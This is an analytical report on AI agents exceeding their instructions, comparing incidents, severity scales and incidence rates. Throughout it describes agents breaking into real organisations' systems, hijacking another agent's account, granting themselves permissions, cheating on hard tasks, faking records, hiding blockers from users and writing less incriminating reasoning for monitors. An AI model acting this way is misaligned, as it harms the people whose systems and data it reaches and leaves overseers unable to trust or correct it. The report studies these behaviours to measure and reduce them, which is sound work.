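The agent in the BrowseComp case broke no stated rule, while Yue's agent did what she had told it not to do. Calling both "going rogue" equates taking a test too literally with disobeying an instruction. This is a good objection to the label, but a weaker one to the claim that the cases share a cause, because persistence can lead an agent to overstep whether or not a rule forbids it. Whether there was a rule matters more for deciding whom to blame.

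Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify because all of the prompts falsely told Claude that it had no internet access. In July, Anthropic said that Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope. By that account, the agents believed their targets were simulated, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face incident knew that they were attacking a real company.

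Anthropic's September reassessment weakened this defence more for some models than for others. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company and proceeded on the assumption that it had permission to attack. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented most of the harm in the Opus 4.7 case, but they look much less dependable for Mythos 5. The two models seem to have failed in different ways, even though both came from Anthropic and the same contractor built their tests.

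The training evidence also differs between companies. OpenAI found that probing of off-limits systems increased during one of its research model's training runs. Anthropic found some biased reasoning in its own training runs, but the rate did not increase as training went on. The companies measured different behaviours, so their results don't conflict, but nobody has yet shown that even the summer incidents have a common origin in training.

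The objection to grouping ROME with the later cases is that the cause of the mining is unknown. The mining resembles those cases because an agent used computers in a way its developers had not intended, but a malicious software package could have produced the same alerts.

The argument for a common cause is convincing for Hugging Face and fairly strong for BrowseComp and AISI's test. It also explains part of what happened in Anthropic's tests. The remedies also suggest that only some of the cases share a cause. OpenAI is adding training that rewards agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. That might have helped with BrowseComp, where Claude had considered that its question might have no answer. It would not have helped with Yue's agent, which needed a technical limit on deleting emails, or with ROME if the mining came from a malicious package.

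### METR's four tiers

METR rates overreach and deception regardless of their cause. The four tiers of its scales run from agents that stayed within the task to agents that resisted an active investigation or shutdown.

Within each tier, METR's AI grader gives a higher overreach score to actions that a person would have found harder to carry out, and a higher deception score to behaviour that investigators would have found harder to detect. The overreach score therefore depends partly on skill. An agent that finds an unknown flaw in a program will score higher than one in the same tier that uses a published password, even if both were equally willing to exceed their limits.

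### IST's levels and the summer incidents

IST's scale is meant to show how close AI systems are to a loss of control, which it defines as people no longer being able to prevent, contain or reverse what a system does. It uses seven warning signs, or "indicators":

- scheming, which means covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to be aligned
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
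- unauthorised resource acquisition
- goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing a goal that the developers didn't intend
- drift, a gradual loss of good behaviour over time

The levels depend on where these signs appear and how they combine.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0: Baseline | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1: Low | Signs only in research or controlled evaluations |
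| 2: Medium | Isolated or sporadic incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3: High | Consistent patterns across different uses, two or more indicators together, or growing frequency, sophistication or coordination |
| 4: Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
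| 5: Emergency | Controls and corrections have failed and harm is occurring at scale, or a system is pursuing misaligned goals with cascading effects |

On 6 August, IST placed the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI incidents at Level 2 because the behaviour had moved from test environments into live systems and all the incidents pointed to the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

Both a lower and a higher rating are defensible. The agents were all in evaluations, the setting Level 1 describes, and none was working for an ordinary customer, but IST counts the incidents as real use because of the systems they affected.

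However, IST finds three indicators in AISI's case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Two together are enough for Level 3. The case also matches two of the Level 4 criteria, because it has three indicators and the agent edited its record after a challenge. IST's scale joins many criteria with "and/or", and it isn't clear whether a case must meet every condition in Level 4's first group or just one. IST doesn't explain why the higher levels don't apply.

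The rating also came before OpenAI's full report, which described measurable harm, hundreds of agents coordinating an attack, and a training run in which serious unauthorised communication had become more common. Level 3 now seems a better fit than Level 2, at least for Hugging Face and AISI's test.

### Rating ROME and BrowseComp

One incident in METR's catalogue comes from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Opus 4.6 and may be the BrowseComp case. METR does not list ROME among its sources, and IST's August rating covers neither case. The ratings below are this report's own, based on the two published scales.

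| Case and explanation | METR: overreach | METR: deception | IST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Lowest tier, or just above it | Lowest tier | Level 1 |
| ROME: wanted money or computing power | Middle of the scale | Lowest tier | Level 1, possibly 2 |
| ROME: repeated a learned habit | Lowest tier, or no rating | Lowest tier | Level 1, possibly 2 |
| ROME: took a security exercise too far | Depends on whether it knew the limits | Lowest tier | Level 1, possibly 2 |
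| ROME: hidden instructions or malicious software | No rating | No rating | No rating |
| ROME: human intruder or employee | No rating | No rating | No rating |

The overreach rating for the BrowseComp case depends on whether encryption with a published password counts as routine security. If it does, Claude bypassed routine security, but the case would still rank near the bottom of its tier because a programmer could have done the same in minutes. On IST's scale, goal misgeneralisation can include meeting a stated objective by unintended methods, which describes the decryption well. The whole incident took place in an evaluation.

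ROME's overreach rating changes most with the explanation for its behavior, because METR counts only what an agent does knowingly. If ROME probed the internal network and opened a tunnel to gather resources, it subverted routine security on purpose. If it was reproducing a familiar series of commands, it may not have known it was crossing a limit, although the network traffic and the bill would have been the same.

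IST's rating is steadier because it depends mainly on where the behaviour occurred. ROME was in training, which suggests Level 1, but if its probes reached machines in real use, IST's reasoning about the summer incidents would support Level 2. The ROME team reported attempts to reach internal resources but didn't say what those resources were or whether any attempt succeeded.

If hidden instructions or malicious software caused the behavior, neither scale would apply, because the agent would have been carrying out someone else's attack. If a teacher model was responsible, the ratings would stay the same but would apply to that model instead of ROME.

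## Was Axios right that such behaviour was no longer rare?

Axios ended its March 2026 story about ROME with the line "AI agents going beyond their prompts are no longer rare". The story gave examples but no count of incidents. ROME exceeded its instructions during training, and none of the other examples clearly showed an agent doing so unprompted in ordinary use.

Axios was right in most senses, but serious oversteps are rare in any single run of routine work. They are common when a task is very hard or something blocks it, and by March people were posting about ten apparent cases a day.

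| Meaning of "rare" | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Per run | How often does an agent overstep in routine work? | Serious cases are rare, minor ones common |
| Per hard task | How often does it overstep when the task is very hard or blocked? | Not rare, though rates vary widely |
| Per organisation | How many organisations have had a case? | Not rare among leading AI developers, unknown elsewhere |
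| In the news | How often do people report a case publicly? | Not rare, even by March |

### How many cases did people report in public?

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, counted public reports from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, five days after the Axios story. The three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They searched X for posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting misconduct or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.

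The search produced 3.39 million posts. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence that an AI had acted covertly or against its user's wishes in real use. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or higher. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents. The monthly count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last.

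The highest-scoring incident, with an 8, was MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh. The data also include the deletion of Summer Yue's emails. In one less famous case, an agent that had lost access to Discord, a chat service, took over another agent's account to keep posting. In another, a Gemini agent changed its own permissions on GitHub so that it could edit files as well as read them.

Most of the 698 incidents (516, or 74%) scored exactly 5. That score means misconduct is a more likely explanation than an ordinary error, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility. Some of the harms the researchers describe are also poor examples of misconduct. Antigravity wiped a drive, apparently by mistake, and a stranger talked another agent into handing over about $270,000 in cryptocurrency tokens, which is closer to hijacking.

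The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. Opus 4.6 agreed with the human reviewers' consensus slightly better than the two reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But 52 posts are too few to reveal a low rate of false alarms. If the model wrongly passed even one post in 400, about 460 of the 895 cases would be false. On the other hand, many people who see an agent misbehave never post about it, some because their work is confidential. The total could therefore be much too high or much too low.

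The rise is harder to dismiss. False alarms should have grown roughly in line with the number of posts that reached the scoring stage, and that number rose only 1.7-fold. Posts expressing a negative reaction to AI in general rose 1.3-fold. So people were probably posting more real cases, but this doesn't show that agents were behaving worse, because people were also using them more. OpenClaw, the software behind both the Rathbun and Yue cases, came out about a month into the study. The calculation that matters is:

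change in cases per run = change in cases ÷ change in runs

If people ran agents twice as often in the last month as in the first, the rate of reported incidents per run rose about 2.5-fold. If they ran them five times as often, the rate barely changed, and if ten times as often, it halved. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had no usage figures. They say the rise in reports could reflect worse behaviour, more use of agents or a greater readiness to report.

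That uncertainty doesn't matter much for judging how often people report such cases. Even if half of the last month's cases were false alarms, people were still reporting about five real ones a day on a single site. Few of these became news. The researchers found only a small fraction of their cases in the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on press reports.

### How often do agents cheat on hard tasks?

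METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March, nearly the same weeks as the Axios story. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. On tasks that take people more than eight hours, METR found that agents cheated in at least 16% of the runs that appeared to succeed.

That is about one in six of the runs that appeared to succeed. Suppose 25 of 100 runs appear to succeed and four of those 25 involve cheating. Those four are 16% of the apparent successes but only 4% of all runs. The share of runs with an attempt to cheat would be higher than 4%, because some attempts fail. The 16% figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust finished work.

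METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests, but its catalogue of 44 incidents includes only 18 cases from those tests. METR chose these as the most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 incidents come from public documents, and METR believes most of them happened in real use. Companies shared the other two anonymously.

The catalogue is better evidence of what agents do than of how often they do it. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent overreached and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even if the user had looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if companies had applied it. That conclusion may not hold for later cases, since OpenAI's agents faked parts of their records in July.

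METR found the public cases by having an AI agent search public documents, and kept the incidents that were described in enough detail. This method favours companies that say little about their failures. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, but Anthropic's large share doesn't show that its models behave worse.

METR also made concessions to get access. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and companies could redact or anonymise private details. METR disclosed that it had made a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. But the companies could not veto the final report, and these concessions would lead it to understate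 incidents, not overstate them. The 16% figure comes from METR's own tests, so it depends less on what companies chose to disclose.

Rates can be much higher when something blocks the agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes office-style tasks in which the agent met a barrier such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products.

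OpenAI also took some of the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the Hugging Face attack, and added an easier target that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never attacked it.

The same system card also reports a test by AISI in which the result was not zero. AISI simulated difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. GPT-6 Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), such as writing harmful code for an open-source project or inventing identities to deceive the project's developers. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra took such actions in only two of 500 runs.

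Nothing in AISI's test was real, and Astra often considered in its reasoning that this might be the case. AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions. A single rate for "hard tasks" would still be misleading, because the same model's rate was 0% in one hacking test and 12% in another, and a clearer instruction reduced the 12% to 0.4%.

### How often do agents overstep in routine work?

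OpenAI's system card has the best figures on this too. To find out how GPT-6 Astra would behave when OpenAI's employees used it for programming, the company replayed 54,218 tasks they had previously given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, then had both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol produce a new last turn. Another AI imitated the responses of the agent's tools. A monitor then graded the behaviour from 0 to 4.

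Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. Level 4 means behaviour that was part of a broader misaligned plan.

| Flags in 54,218 replayed tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Level 3 | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
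| Level 4 | None | None |

GPT-6 Astra did something seriously objectionable in about one task in 1,600 and something mildly objectionable in about one in seven, so whether overstepping is rare depends heavily on what counts. Many of the minor flags are for things like overstating confidence or success, which few people would call going rogue.

In one of the serious cases, an employee asked GPT-6 Astra to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service without permission and used it to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat program. Another case is less clear. An employee asked for an emergency release straight from unreviewed code, and Astra added an exception to a safeguard that allowed releases only from the main version. It should have asked first, but the employee had requested what the safeguard was there to prevent.

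The replay has several weaknesses as a measure of ordinary use:

- **Setting.** The tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, who may give agents harder work and wider access than most users do. OpenAI itself warns against treating the results as a direct measure of safety outside the company.
- **Realism.** When another AI had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose GPT-6 Astra's replay 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would get 50%.
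- **Recognising the test.** GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected an evaluation in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.
- **What the monitor could see.** The monitor judged the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra puts less incriminating information there. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be missed cases.

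The forum post *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* objects to drawing conclusions about a model's alignment from flags raised in mundane tasks. As AISI's test showed, the objection is sound for predicting whether a model would do something terrible in an unusual situation. But mundane tasks are the right ones to study for measuring how often agents overstep in mundane work.

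Claude Opus 4.6 performed two decryptions across 1,266 BrowseComp questions, a rate of 0.16%. OpenAI's serious flags occurred at a rate of the same order of magnitude, but the two figures measure different behaviour, so the similarity may well be a coincidence.

### Does Anthropic's rate of 43 in a million apply elsewhere?

A much lower figure comes from Anthropic's first review of its hacking tests, which found six runs in 141,006 that had broken into real organisations' systems:

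6 ÷ 141,006 = 0.0000426, or about 0.004%

At that rate, a million runs would produce about 43 break-ins. This doesn't show that an agent has a 99.996% chance of behaving properly.

First, it includes only one severe outcome. An agent that cheated inside the exercise, tried to reach an outside system and failed, or misreported its results would not be counted among the six. OpenAI's serious flags cover a much wider range of behaviour, which is one reason the rate of those flags is about 15 times higher even for GPT-6 Astra.

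Second, the 141,006 runs include any in which the agent solved the exercise as intended or had no way to reach the internet. Those runs lower the rate but don't show what an agent does when it is stuck and has a way out. In AISI's July test, where both conditions applied, ten of 122 runs (8.2%) involved unsanctioned actions, more than 1,900 times Anthropic's rate. AISI counted attempted deception as well as break-ins, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

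The six runs were also not independent, because four came from the exercise whose fictional target had a real company's name. The rate might have been 14 in a million instead of 43 without that coincidence, and could have been several times higher if the same thing had happened in a few more exercises.

The figure of 43 in a million is how often Anthropic's agents broke into real systems in one collection of hacking tests, and it is neither an upper nor a lower limit for ordinary work. Few users ask an agent to break into computers, and commercial products have filters that these tests often lack. But users give agents their real email, files and passwords, so an agent can do damage without breaking into anything.

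### How many organisations have had a case?

Even a low rate per run produces many cases when an organisation runs enough agents. If each task has probability *p* of a serious overstep and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* tasks is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Oversteps can be rare for each user and still almost certain for a large employer. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.063%, an organisation has about a 6% chance of at least one serious case in 100 tasks, 47% in 1,000 and 96% in 5,000. A large software company could run 5,000 tasks in days. The real chances depend on the company's tasks and how much access it gives its agents.

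Among leading AI developers, such cases are clearly not rare. By August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported "sandbox escape behavior" in internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). "Escape" is too strong for Anthropic's three incidents, where internet access was already enabled, but these are three of the four companies in METR's assessment. The fourth, Google, had the Antigravity case.

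Developers are unusual because they run the newest models on the hardest tasks and search the records for misconduct. They also give agents a lot of freedom. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a summary of METR's findings, reports that internal agents often have permissions comparable to human employees' and that METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of what the agents did.

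These counts don't show what share of hospitals, banks or small businesses have had a case. Many probably couldn't tell, because they would have to keep and read their agents' records to find out. A survey asking managers whether an agent had ever overstepped its instructions would partly measure how closely they had checked.

### Did agents behave better by December 2026?

OpenAI's results improved, worsened and improved again within a few months. In one set of its tests, agents worked in realistic office programs with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, though every task had a safe solution. Without special instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a leak of private data, in 18.8% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. When OpenAI added the policy its products use, which tells the agent when to stop and ask, the rates fell to 8.0%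 for Sol and 3.0% for Astra.

OpenAI had planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but it confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. One reason was that the model was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, according to Zeff (2026) in the Wall Street Journal story *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*.

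The other reason was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". GPT-6.1 Astra continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in both respects. It was also better at finishing difficult tasks without help. The two changes may be related, since an agent that stops to ask permission finishes fewer tasks alone, but OpenAI's public explanation doesn't establish that. The explanation also includes no rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the decline was.

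OpenAI gave up a finished model that was more capable than its earlier ones, partly because the model didn't reliably stay within what users had asked for. This is some evidence that the problem was still common enough to matter commercially. But OpenAI's tests also caught the problem before release, which the ROME team's published tests were not designed to do.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers these omissions under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex made them much less common.

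Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card as finding more signs that the model knew when it was being tested. A model that behaves better partly because it recognises the test may improve less in real work, so the workplace result probably overstates the gain somewhat.

The total number of cases can also rise even as each run becomes less likely to produce one. GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's replay, but if the number of agent runs more than doubles over the same period, people will still see more serious oversteps.
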